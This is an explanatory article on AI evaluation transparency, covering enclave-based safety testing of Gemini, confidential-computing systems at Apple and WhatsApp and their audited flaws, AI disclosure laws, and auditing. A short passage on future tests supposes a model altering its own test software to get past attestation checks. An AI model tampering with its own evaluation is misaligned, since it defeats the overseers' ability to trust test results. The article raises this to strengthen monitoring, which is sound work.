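Small samples are a familiar problem that evaluators can address by publishing a margin of error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), uses the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks. Its 95 percent confidence interval would be 74 to 89 percent. If it succeeded on 830 of 1,000 tasks, the interval would be about 81 to 85 percent. From the wider range alone, a reader would know not to rank this model below one that scored 87 out of 100.

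### What national institutes want evaluators to publish

The Canadian guidance is part of a series by members of an international network of government AI institutes. According to UK AISI, the British member, the network began in November 2024 and also includes Singapore, the United States, Japan and the European Union. The network's longer guide, NAAIMES (2026), focuses on automated evaluations, in which software commonly grades the answers, while the Canadian post covers all kinds of evaluations, including those that people grade.

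Its starting point is that evaluators should be as open as they can. It asks them to publish at least five things, and the technical report on the Gemini tests covers some of these much better than others:

| What evaluators should publish | What the technical report contains |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the test and the use it applies to | The purpose was to demonstrate the method |
| How they measured the results | Detailed security steps, but no grading rules or number of questions |
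| Which model they tested, and its settings | The model's name and the hardware, but not settings such as the degree of randomness in its answers |
| Limits and statistical uncertainty | Three limits on security, but no scores that could have a margin of error |
| Conflicts of interest | Each author's employer, but no statement about funding |

Trask and colleagues' paper describes a method, so it would be unfair to fault it for leaving out what a full safety evaluation should contain, and the Canadian guidance is voluntary. But Singapore's institute belongs to the network, and its test gave the public no more results than AVERI's did.

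The guidance does support much of the secrecy in the pilot. It advises evaluators to withhold dangerous material, methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, and questions that could end up in training data. It also suggests that impartial third parties hold secret test sets and run the tests themselves. When data is sensitive, it recommends that evaluators publish how they created and checked the questions, possibly with invented examples, instead of the questions themselves.

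ISED also distinguishes between audiences. Developers may need a detailed account of a model's weaknesses to fix them, while governments and other trusted bodies may receive sensitive details under controls. This would justify a confidential report from AVERI to Google, but it does not justify withholding every result from the public. The three kinds of material that the guidance would withhold do not include an overall score.

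### Ties between the testers and Google

Of the technical report's 30 authors, 15 list Google as an affiliation and another eight list OpenMined. Trask, the lead author, lists both. Of the rest, four are from AVERI, two from MLCommons and one from Singapore's institute. Most of the account therefore comes from people who built the system or work for the company under test. They did disclose weaknesses in their own design, which makes the rest of the account more credible.

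Brundage said in a reply quoted by MINT Research that AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI's policy is to refuse cash from leading AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free use of models from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind. OpenMined names Google among its early funders and thanks Brundage for helping to guide PySyft.

The other partners also have links to Google. People from both Google and AVERI have taken part in MLCommons' working group on AI risk, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Working groups like this one wrote AILuminate's criteria for judging answers, but the consortium obtained the questions under strict confidentiality agreements and did not share them broadly with the groups' members. Google DeepMind also works with MLCommons and a Singapore government agency on other safety benchmarks, according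 to MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact*.

These links are unsurprising in a small field and are not evidence that anybody softened a finding. They would matter less if people could read the findings. Meta paid the firm that reviewed its housing ads, but outsiders could read that firm's figures, whereas they have none to examine for Gemini.

Brundage has suggested that the industry could pay for audits from a common fund, or that companies could pay auditors but not choose them. Either change would help with auditors' financial conflicts of interest but leave open who sees the results.

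### Whose secrets the enclave kept

The Gemini pilot protected Google's model weights, which are company property, and the evaluators' questions, which were kept secret so that the test would stay useful. Neither contained citizens' personal data. The same technology can protect such data, and Trask and colleagues mention an MLCommons project that tests medical AI on patients' private data without the data leaving the institution that holds it.

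Keeping the test questions secret benefits the public, because a safety test works only as long as developers cannot prepare for it, and questions about weapons could be harmful if they leaked. Google's secrecy also benefits the public if it keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, but this argument is weaker for an inexpensive model that anyone could already use through Google's service.

The pilot also removes a common reason for refusing outside tests. The 2020 paper predicted that companies would find it harder to insist on a copy of people's data once they could process the data without seeing it. Developers now face a similar difficulty. Google has tested a commercial model in an enclave with outsiders' secret questions, so it can't easily tell a regulator that such a test would require it to give up its weights. This benefits even citizens who never see a score, because evaluators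 could use the method to find dangers they would otherwise miss.

But evaluators gain this only if the developer agrees to a test or the law requires one, and Google's participation was voluntary. A company could also offer private double-blind tests to avoid a test with public results. Brundage argues in *The Launch of AVERI* that competing AI companies need to trust each other to follow common standards, so that none can get ahead by cutting corners. A confidential report to Google can't give its competitors that trust either.

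When the parties approve the code, they could also settle publication in advance by approving a program that sends the full answers to the evaluator and the score to a public website. The developer would then have agreed to publication before knowing the score, and could not hold back a bad one. To prevent the trick with 27 versions, the program could also publish how many versions of the model had been tested. This arrangement would be easiest if software in the enclave graded the answers. If people grade them, as AVERI's staff did, a contract would have to require publication.

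### The next tests

Trask and colleagues want to extend the method to clusters of chips, which the largest models need. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could leak information about a model. Trask and colleagues expect the human work of legal agreements and code reviews to remain a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

They also speculate that an enclave could catch a model that tampers with its own test. If the model altered the software around it, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would shut down. But the checks they describe take fingerprints as the software loads, and they warn that someone who could log in to a badly configured enclave might change the code after the attestation. To catch a model doing this, the enclave would have to keep measuring its software during the test.

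NIST, the American standards agency, is trying two approaches. It is starting a program that tests models on hidden data in an isolated environment, beginning with image analysis. Developers who take part have to trust the agency to run the test. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is studying the approach used with Gemini. NIST's announcement, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), describes a research agreement the center signed with OpenMined in March to develop evaluations in which the model, the data or the test stays confidential. The work will inform voluntary standards, but the announcement does not mention publishing test results.

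## Enclaves that protect users: Apple and WhatsApp

In the Gemini pilot, an enclave hid Google's model from its testers. Apple and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, use similar technology to keep themselves from seeing their users' data. These systems are the best counterexample to the claim that compliance proofs mainly protect corporate secrets.

The companies need this technology because the largest AI models don't fit on a phone. These models have to run on a server, which normally has to read the user's request. Homomorphic encryption would let a server compute on data it can't read, but Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) notes that it doesn't yet scale to large language models. The request therefore has to be readable on the server, and users want to know that nobody can copy it from there.

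### How an iPhone chooses a server

Apple uses Private Cloud Compute for AI requests that are too demanding for its phones, tablets and laptops. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the path of a request:

1. The phone asks for suitable servers. Its message contains a single-use credential, which shows that the request is valid without identifying the user. The message passes through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
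2. Apple's load balancer, the system that shares out the work, proposes a small group of servers.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation. If the fingerprint of a server's software isn't in a public log, the phone won't send that server anything it can read.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it.
5. One of them runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request.

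Apple protects the whole server instead of one area of its processor, but the phone relies on an attestation just as it would with an enclave. The servers have no remote login, so staff can't look inside even during an emergency. Log entries can leave a server only if Apple has specified their type in advance.

The relay and the small groups limit the harm one compromised server can do. If Apple had 10,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for 50 of them at random, one compromised server could read at most about one request in 200. The attacker couldn't choose whose requests to read, because the relay hides users' identities from the load balancer.

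### What the public log adds

The log contains the fingerprints of all the code that runs on the servers. Apple can add entries but can't remove one without detection. It promises to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days, or sooner if the relevant updates come out first.

If a government pressed Apple to run a version of the software that secretly copied requests, that version would have a new fingerprint. Phones would not use it unless Apple listed it in the log. Apple would then have to publish the software, and researchers could find the copying function. The copying could continue for up to 90 days before publication, and somebody would still have to notice it. The log therefore makes secret copying risky for Apple but not impossible. The phone's check is also Apple's software, so users depend on somebody noticing if an update removes it.

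Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists what researchers receive to help them look:

- The software image of every version in use, which they can compare with the log.
- The source code of certain key components, under a limited-use license. These include the phone's attestation check and the filter that decides which log entries may leave a server.
- A Virtual Research Environment, which runs the server software on a Mac so that researchers can test and alter it.
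- Rewards of up to $1 million for reporting serious flaws.

Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security firm Sentry, used the research environment to find a flaw in the program that prepares a server as it starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the program unpacked files without checking where they would go. An attacker who supplied the server's configuration could overwrite files and redirect data about the server's AI work to an outside computer. In Apple's published source code, the function for validating part of that configuration was empty. Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000, according to Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026). The flaw was in genuine Apple software, so checking for a matching fingerprint could not reveal it.

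Outsiders can't inspect the data centers in the same way, so the public has to rely on Apple and the people it hires to check the hardware. Apple says it takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing the server, and that an observer from outside the company monitors later checks. Apple (2026) has released a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which examined Apple's controls over preparing the servers in the year to April 2026.

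### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple began running some AI requests in Google's data centers, on Intel processors and Nvidia chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* commits the company to the same five core requirements there, including public inspection of the software. Apple's devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved.

In some respects the design is more demanding than the Gemini pilot's, where Google's own services verified the attestation and outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestations that rest on at least two independent vendors. It also keeps a tamper-evident record of all the Google hardware in the system. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines so that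 outsiders can inspect it.

However, the full protections were not in place at the start. Apple wrote that the system would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, and it promised to release the software images, research tools and an updated security guide later. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the guide was still to come and that Apple's own servers would keep running alongside Google's. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, has recorded the table of contents of a revised guide, which lists no chapter on Google Cloud. Apple has made the same commitments for Google's data centers as for its own, but during the preview outsiders had much less evidence that it was keeping them at Google's.

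### WhatsApp's private AI processing

WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so Meta can't normally read people's messages. But if a user wants an AI summary of a long group chat, a server has to process the messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced an optional system that processes them inside enclaves.

A WhatsApp request takes much the same path as at Apple, but two outside companies are involved. Fastly relays requests to hide the user's internet address, and Cloudflare maintains the log of software fingerprints, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). The phone disconnects if the enclave can't show that its software is in the log. This makes it harder for Meta to cheat alone, although only a contract prevents Meta and Fastly from combining what they know.

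Meta hired Trail of Bits, the firm that forged the quantum proof, to review the system before launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, describe 12 engineer-weeks of work by six consultants, who had full access to the source code. They found no indication that Meta could see users' data during processing or that the system kept it afterwards. They also found 28 issues that could weaken these protections or make them harder to check:

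| Outcome | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| All issues | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Several of the serious faults would have let a phone accept an attestation that it should have rejected or that proved less than it seemed to. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains most of them:

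- **Inputs outside the fingerprint.** The enclave loaded some settings after the chip had measured the software, and the measurement also left out tables that describe the machine's hardware. A malicious insider could have used either to get at messages while the fingerprint still matched. Meta now restricts the settings and checks the tables as the machine starts.
- **Old attestations.** The attestation contained no random number from the phone. Anyone who broke into one enclave once could have reused its attestation indefinitely on a fake server. Meta added the random number.
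- **Unverified updates.** Phones accepted the firmware's own report of which security updates it had, and compromised firmware could have given a false answer. They now check a certificate that AMD, the maker of the processor, has signed.

Hess and colleagues also found that a phone could accept an entry in a test log that nobody monitored. Meta fixed this too.

Trail of Bits wrote that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the full report lists two of the eight high-severity issues as only partly fixed. One of the eight was that outsiders can't rebuild the software from public code. In the reviewers' example, a Meta developer slips a weakened startup program into an approved version, and independent reviewers miss it because it behaves normally in tests. Meta replied that it had automated its builds and was working to make them easier to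 reproduce.

The public can read the Trail of Bits report, which includes Meta's reasons for leaving some issues open, and a second audit by the security company NCC Group. Together they list 49 weaknesses, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Meta also promised to publish the software images and the source code of certain components. Hess and colleagues advised Meta to set a maximum delay for publishing each image, as Apple has done.

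### The review of Google's Private AI Compute

Google offers a similar service, Private AI Compute, which gives phones access to larger models. NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing it in 2025, including 15 on the public report. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) rated the most notable problems as low risk. One was that, under certain conditions, someone might work out who had sent requests by studying their timing.

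In the 100 days, experts examined much of what Google built on top of the confidential-computing platform. The review excluded the platform itself, the AMD-based technology that isolates data in several of the servers. It is reasonable to review a chip maker's technology separately, but users' privacy depends on it.

The reviewers also relied on Google for some of their evidence. To check that a crashing program wouldn't save users' data, they watched over a shared screen as Google crashed three programs. They couldn't rule out that other programs handled the data.

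Google's system also gives users less to check than Apple's. An iPhone compares a server's attestation with a public log. A phone that uses Private AI Compute relies on a key that Google stores, and a central Google system controls which enclaves may use it. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue employee, but not if Google "as a whole organization" decides to expose their data. At the time of the review, Google published the fingerprints of its server software but not the software itself, so outsiders could see that a program had changed but not what it did. In its technical brief, Google called the review a first step and promised deeper independent checks.

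Anderson and colleagues consider Google's power unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip that reads the data could build in a secret channel that leaks the data. Apple designs its own chips, so the same argument applies to Apple. Its log would expose a change to the software, but not such a channel in the hardware.

### When the attacker has the machine

Enclaves offer weaker protection against someone with physical access to the machine. Trail of Bits notes that researchers have recently published physical attacks on AMD's and Intel's enclaves. Such attacks generally extract secrets by tampering with a computer's memory, disturbing its processor or measuring its behavior. Hess and colleagues write that AMD's technology was not designed to withstand advanced attacks of this kind.

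An attacker who extracts the key that signs attestations can sign a report that names any software. The signature is genuine, so a phone can't tell that the report is false. If phones accept attestations from any genuine chip, one compromised chip could be enough, even one in someone's home. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system had this weakness because nothing tied an attestation to Meta's own machines. Meta has since published the identities of its authorized machines in an external log.

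An attestation is therefore good evidence about software only if there is also good evidence about who has had access to the chip. It still offers strong protection against a remote hacker or a curious employee without access to the hardware, but less against the company that owns the machine, which is the party these systems are meant to exclude. A regulator would face the same problem if an AI developer ran its own enclave, and might reasonably ask for independent control of the hardware.

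Some attacks need no physical access. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* from 2026 list flaws in both AMD's and Intel's enclave firmware. One flaw could have let malicious software on the host machine compromise data in AMD enclaves, and Google has blocked it. A phone that doesn't check whether a chip has the latest updates could accept an attestation from one with a known flaw.

### Secret data and open code

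The three systems hide the same kind of data but let outsiders examine very different amounts of the software:

| | Apple's own servers | WhatsApp | Google's Private AI Compute in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the attestation | The user's phone | The user's phone, for the first enclave | Google's central system |
| Who maintains the log | Apple | Cloudflare | Google |
| What outsiders can examine | Software images, some source code and a test environment | Two audit reports, plus the images and code that Meta promised | Fingerprints, some open-source code and an audit summary |

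Apple's system shows that a company can keep users' data secret and still let outsiders inspect the code that handles it. Swiss Post likewise released its code while keeping ballots secret. A company that cites users' privacy as a reason to hide its software should therefore have to explain why Apple's approach wouldn't work. It may have other reasons, such as trade secrets, but those protect the company rather than its users.

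Public inspection doesn't replace paid reviews. Trail of Bits had access to Meta's internal systems and found serious faults before any user was at risk. Selmanaj found Apple's flaw about two years after Apple introduced the system, but he didn't need Apple to hire him or approve his questions.

### The model inside the enclave

These systems prove how a server handles data, but they don't prove that the model reading the data is safe or fair. If WhatsApp's model regularly left one person's objections out of group chat summaries, every attestation would still be valid.

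Outsiders can't easily examine the models themselves. Meta puts fingerprints of its model weights and prompts in the log, but shows the contents only to contractors who sign confidentiality agreements. The fingerprints covered the contents of the files but not their names, so in the reviewers' example, a dishonest engineer could make WhatsApp use the instructions for short conversations on long ones without changing the fingerprint. Meta left this low-severity issue open. Apple's research environment runs demonstration models, and Apple's list of what it will publish covers executable software but does not mention the weights.

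Privacy also makes it harder to test whether the model serves some users worse than others, because neither the company nor researchers can see or sample real requests. Researchers can still send invented messages from their own phones or ask volunteers to share their results.

The log could help connect a separate safety test to the model that people use. If evaluators published the fingerprint of the weights they had tested, a phone could refuse to send data to an enclave with different weights. Phones running WhatsApp couldn't do this in the version that Trail of Bits reviewed. They check only the first enclave, which then checks the ones that run the model. Meta told the reviewers that it was exploring ways to pass those later checks on to the phone.

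## Trade secrets in AI transparency laws

Apple and Meta chose how much to reveal about their privacy systems. Legislators have begun to decide some of what developers of certain AI models must disclose. A compliance proof could add to those disclosures or replace them, so it has to be judged against what the laws already make public.

### What developers must publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, both deal with catastrophic risk. New York defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might help somebody make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

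The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of SB 53, requires large developers to publish two documents:

- A framework that covers ten topics. These include the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, its protection of unreleased weights from theft, and its use of outside evaluators. The developer has to follow its own framework.
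- A transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. It must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Under California's bill, the developer decides how demanding its framework is. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies most of California's wording but requires the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail".

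Both laws let developers redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts a passage must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

Neither law gives anyone a right to read the redacted text. An earlier bill, also on the New York State Senate's site, would have let the state's attorney general see the unredacted document on request, but the rewritten act omits this right. The attorney general can still sue a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and could argue that a redaction was unnecessary. But without seeing the redacted text, the attorney general would find it hard to know which redactions to challenge.

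Some information goes only to the government. New York developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California allows 15 days. Large developers in both states must also send officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All these reports are exempt from public-records requests. Starting in 2027, California will publish an annual report of anonymized totals, under the text of the statute on Counsel Stack. That report must also leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret.

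### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Under Article 78, the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the act must keep such material confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need.

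Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train each general-purpose model. The act's preamble says the summary should be broad rather than technical, partly to protect trade secrets. Under the Commission's 2025 template, a large company names the main public data sets it used and lists the top 10 percent of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A newspaper might find its website on that list, but the list doesn't identify individual books.

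### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

A similar California law, AB 2013, applies to generative AI systems available to Californians, whatever the developer's size. Since January 1, 2026, developers have had to publish a high-level summary of the data sets they used. The summary must state, among other things, where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no clause that lets developers redact trade secrets.

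On December 29, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over the state's training data law. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company calls its data sets "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to Goodwin's (2026) summary of the complaint, xAI argues that developers invest heavily in finding good data and that forced publication would destroy the value of this work. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and American courts treat trade secrets as property. xAI also claims that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and is unconstitutionally vague.

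xAI sought an injunction against California's law on disclosing generative AI training data, saying it would give competitors "a roadmap" to the company's methods, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The law's stated purpose was to help consumers compare AI systems. California told the appeals court that the law advanced "an important governmental interest" in transparency, Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported.

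In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's lawsuit continued. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue, since the state would not rule out enforcing the law against the company. But xAI had to show that the information the law covers would qualify as a trade secret, and its argument was too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The ruling was only on a temporary order, so xAI could still win with better evidence.

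The evidence so far favors the state. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries, and Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* argues that xAI must therefore explain how its situation differs. Their compliance may also show that a developer can satisfy the law with a summary too general to tell anyone much. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from an advocacy group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secrets. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because a company's selection of material can be a trade secret even if the individual items are not.

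xAI has a stronger point about timing. AB 2013 covers systems that developers released before the legislature passed it in 2024, so their makers had no warning that they would have to describe the data.

On November 18, 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to overturn Bernal's decision. The court had not published a ruling by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law remains in force in the meantime.

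Even if California wins, an illustrator who suspects that Grok was trained on one of her drawings will get only clues, such as a data set's name and collection dates. AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works. A zero-knowledge proof could show whether her drawing is on a hidden list, but not whether the list is complete.

### How redaction could defeat the purpose

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, warned of two ways developers could avoid accountability by invoking trade secrets under bills then before legislators in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan.

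Developers can legally withhold a lot of information as trade secrets, because the definition is so broad that almost any valuable information can qualify. For example, a developer might invent an efficient safety test that a rival could copy as soon as it understood the basic idea. The developer could then redact its entire description of the test, and readers could not judge whether the test was any good.

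Companies also have an incentive to overclaim by calling information a trade secret whenever they can argue for it, even if their real motive is to avoid embarrassment. Usually nobody finds out whether the claim is valid unless a court examines it. A law without a way to challenge redactions therefore treats them all as valid.

Hattingh proposed that developers should not be able to withhold a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Developers could still redact it on other grounds, such as public safety. Hattingh also proposed that the attorney general should receive each redaction with its justification, and be able to contest it after hearing the developer's side. American rules on hazardous chemicals already work much like this, and also let members of the public petition for a challenge.

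California, New York and Illinois later adopted laws that include neither change, and New York's final act gives officials less access than the bill Hattingh analyzed.

He also argued that states should act early, because generous rules now could make stricter ones unconstitutional later. Courts ask whether a company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that its information would stay secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Environmental Protection Agency had promised to keep Monsanto's pesticide data confidential. The Supreme Court held that publishing this data would be a taking, but that publishing data Monsanto submitted after a new law ended the promise would not.

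A federal appeals court went further in 2002, when it struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. Nobody had promised Philip Morris secrecy, but the court found it sufficient that the country had long left the ingredients secret. If AI developers redact what they like for ten years, they could make the same argument.

The two cases also suggest that xAI's task is hard. California never promised to keep xAI's data secret, so *Monsanto* does little to help the company. xAI would need the Ninth Circuit to accept reasoning like that in the tobacco case, but the AI industry has had little time to establish customary practices.

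### The case for redaction

Some of the information is dangerous to publish. The frameworks must describe how a developer protects the weights of unreleased models, and a full account could help someone steal them. A report on whether a model can help make a pathogen may have to discuss the steps where the model helped most. Hattingh accepts redaction for these reasons and would change only the rule for trade secrets.

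The commercial argument also has some merit. If competitors could read about a new testing method the day after its inventor used it, the inventor would have less reason to fund such work, including work on safety. But this is a reason to withhold the method from competitors, not from officials bound to secrecy.

A ban on redacting trade secrets might also achieve less than expected, because developers write their own frameworks, and a company that couldn't redact a paragraph might write a vaguer one instead. With a redaction, readers can at least see that something is missing.

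### A human auditor

Instead of relying on cryptography, a developer can let a trusted person read the secret material and report on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) gives the most detailed plan for this. It argues that openness alone can't justify trust in the leading AI companies, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, would-be buyers and security testers.

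Under the plan, auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models. They would assess four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction. They would check the company's own claims and compare its practices with regulations and the industry's best practices.

The plan grades audits by AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

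- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
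- At AAL-3 the auditor takes still less for granted.
- At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company.

The top two levels aren't feasible yet, so a company determined to deceive its auditor might succeed. Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for research that would make these levels feasible.

Depending on the level, auditors would see the inner workings of models, the training process, the company's use of computing power and its governance records, and they would interview staff. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyze or summarize material that no auditor may see directly. The Gemini pilot, in which Brundage's own organization took part, tried another technique of this kind.

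Each report would follow a standard structure and state the audit's scope, its assurance level, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The company's board and executives would get the full version, as would regulators in some cases. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted copy. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, since a model can change within days of an audit.

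The obvious weakness is that companies would hire their own examiners. The plan has several safeguards against this:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor.
- People who moved between AI companies and auditing firms, in either direction, would have to wait before taking up the new role.
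- A nonprofit body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as an American board does for firms that audit public companies.

The paper also calls for urgent work on making auditors' pay depend less on the company they audit. Brundage's institute promotes such audits, so he has a stake in the idea, though the paper's many contributors include academics and people from other evaluation groups.

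Unlike a proof, an auditor can judge whether a safety test was reasonable and can notice a problem that nobody thought to ask about, as the expert who read New York's DNA software did. But the public has to trust the auditor's honesty and skill.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the requirement into law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

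The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year from January 1, 2028. Its disclosure and redaction rules closely follow California's, but the auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, take no notes and keep it confidential.

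The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material failures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also cover the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The developer makes those redactions under the same rules as before. State officials also get only the redacted copy, and when they ask for access to the report, their access is "subject to the redactions" that the law allows. The act exempts any unredacted report that officials have from public-records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, but the act does not say how.

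| Law | What the public gets | Who has a right to see what the developer withholds |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework and risk summaries, with redactions | Nobody named |
| California, AB 2013 | Summary of training data | Nobody named |
| New York, RAISE Act | Framework and risk summaries, with redactions | Nobody named |
| Illinois | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The auditor |
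| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | The European Commission, for the documentation it requests |

The Illinois audit is narrower than the one Brundage and colleagues propose. It covers compliance with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, so it mostly checks whether the developer published what it should have and followed its own framework. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily and might then cite the result, as critics of audit-washing fear. Readers could at least compare the framework with those of other companies if the important parts weren't redacted.

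Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The act also sets no waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, and it creates no body to oversee auditors.

The audit covers the rules on redaction, so in Illinois someone outside the company will be able to compare the redacted text with the original. Hattingh doubted that this would achieve much in unclear cases. Deciding whether something is a trade secret takes evidence and legal argument, and an auditor with a much broader job may lack both the interest and the expertise.

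### A proof beside the black bar

A proof could make redactions easier to check without revealing the redacted information. Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that gives useful help with 40 or more of 400 questions about making pathogens. In the transparency report for its new model, the developer writes that the model helped with [redacted] questions, which is below the limit. The developer says it redacted the number because publishing it would show criminals which company's model to try.

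Under the present laws, readers have to take its word for this. The developer could do three more things:

1. On the day it publishes the report, it also publishes a commitment to the full version.
2. It proves that the public version matches the full one except where the public version shows a redaction.
3. It proves that the hidden number is below 40.

With the commitment alone, a judge who later ordered the developer to produce the full text could tell whether the developer had rewritten it. The two proofs concern a short document, so they should need far less computing power than the proofs about large models.

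The proofs would not show that the reported number is true. A developer whose testers had counted 52 could write 31 in its report and still make a valid proof about the 31. In Illinois, the auditor could compare the report with the test records and then digitally sign the commitment. The public would then know that the proof referred to a document the auditor had checked. The signed algorithm in the design for DNA software similarly links a result to a regulator's approval.

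A proof also cannot show that the redaction was necessary. Somebody with authority has to read the redacted number and judge whether it is a trade secret or would help criminals.

### A proof in place of the passage

The developer might prefer to publish no passage at all. Its report would state only that the model met the company's threshold for biological risk, with a proof attached.

Besides the number, the public would lose details of how the model was tested. The full passage might have explained that the testers allowed the model one attempt at each question and no internet access, which would lead an expert to suspect that it was capable of more. The public would also be unable to see how results changed from one model to the next. If the previous model had helped with 6 questions and this one with 39, both would receive the same certificate, although the newer model is one question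 short of the limit.

A developer has to describe, justify and keep whatever it redacts. If it uses a certificate in place of a passage, it has redacted nothing, so those duties would not apply either. An auditor with a right to the unredacted version would see only the certificate.

| | Proof beside a redacted passage | Proof instead of the passage |
|---|---|---|
| What readers see | The surrounding text, the gap and its justification, and a checked claim | A checked claim |
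| What the developer must keep | The full text, for five years | Possibly nothing beyond the certificate |
| What an auditor can compare | The hidden words with the test records | Only what the auditor thinks to ask for |
| Who can reopen the matter | Anyone who can order the developer to produce the text | Someone who first has to find out what the text would have contained |

A developer with a real secret therefore does not need the second arrangement, because redaction hides the number just as well. Leaving the passage out only frees the developer from having to explain itself and keep a record. Lawmakers could still accept a proof alone from a developer that would otherwise disclose nothing, such as one too small for the law to cover, but large developers already have to disclose.

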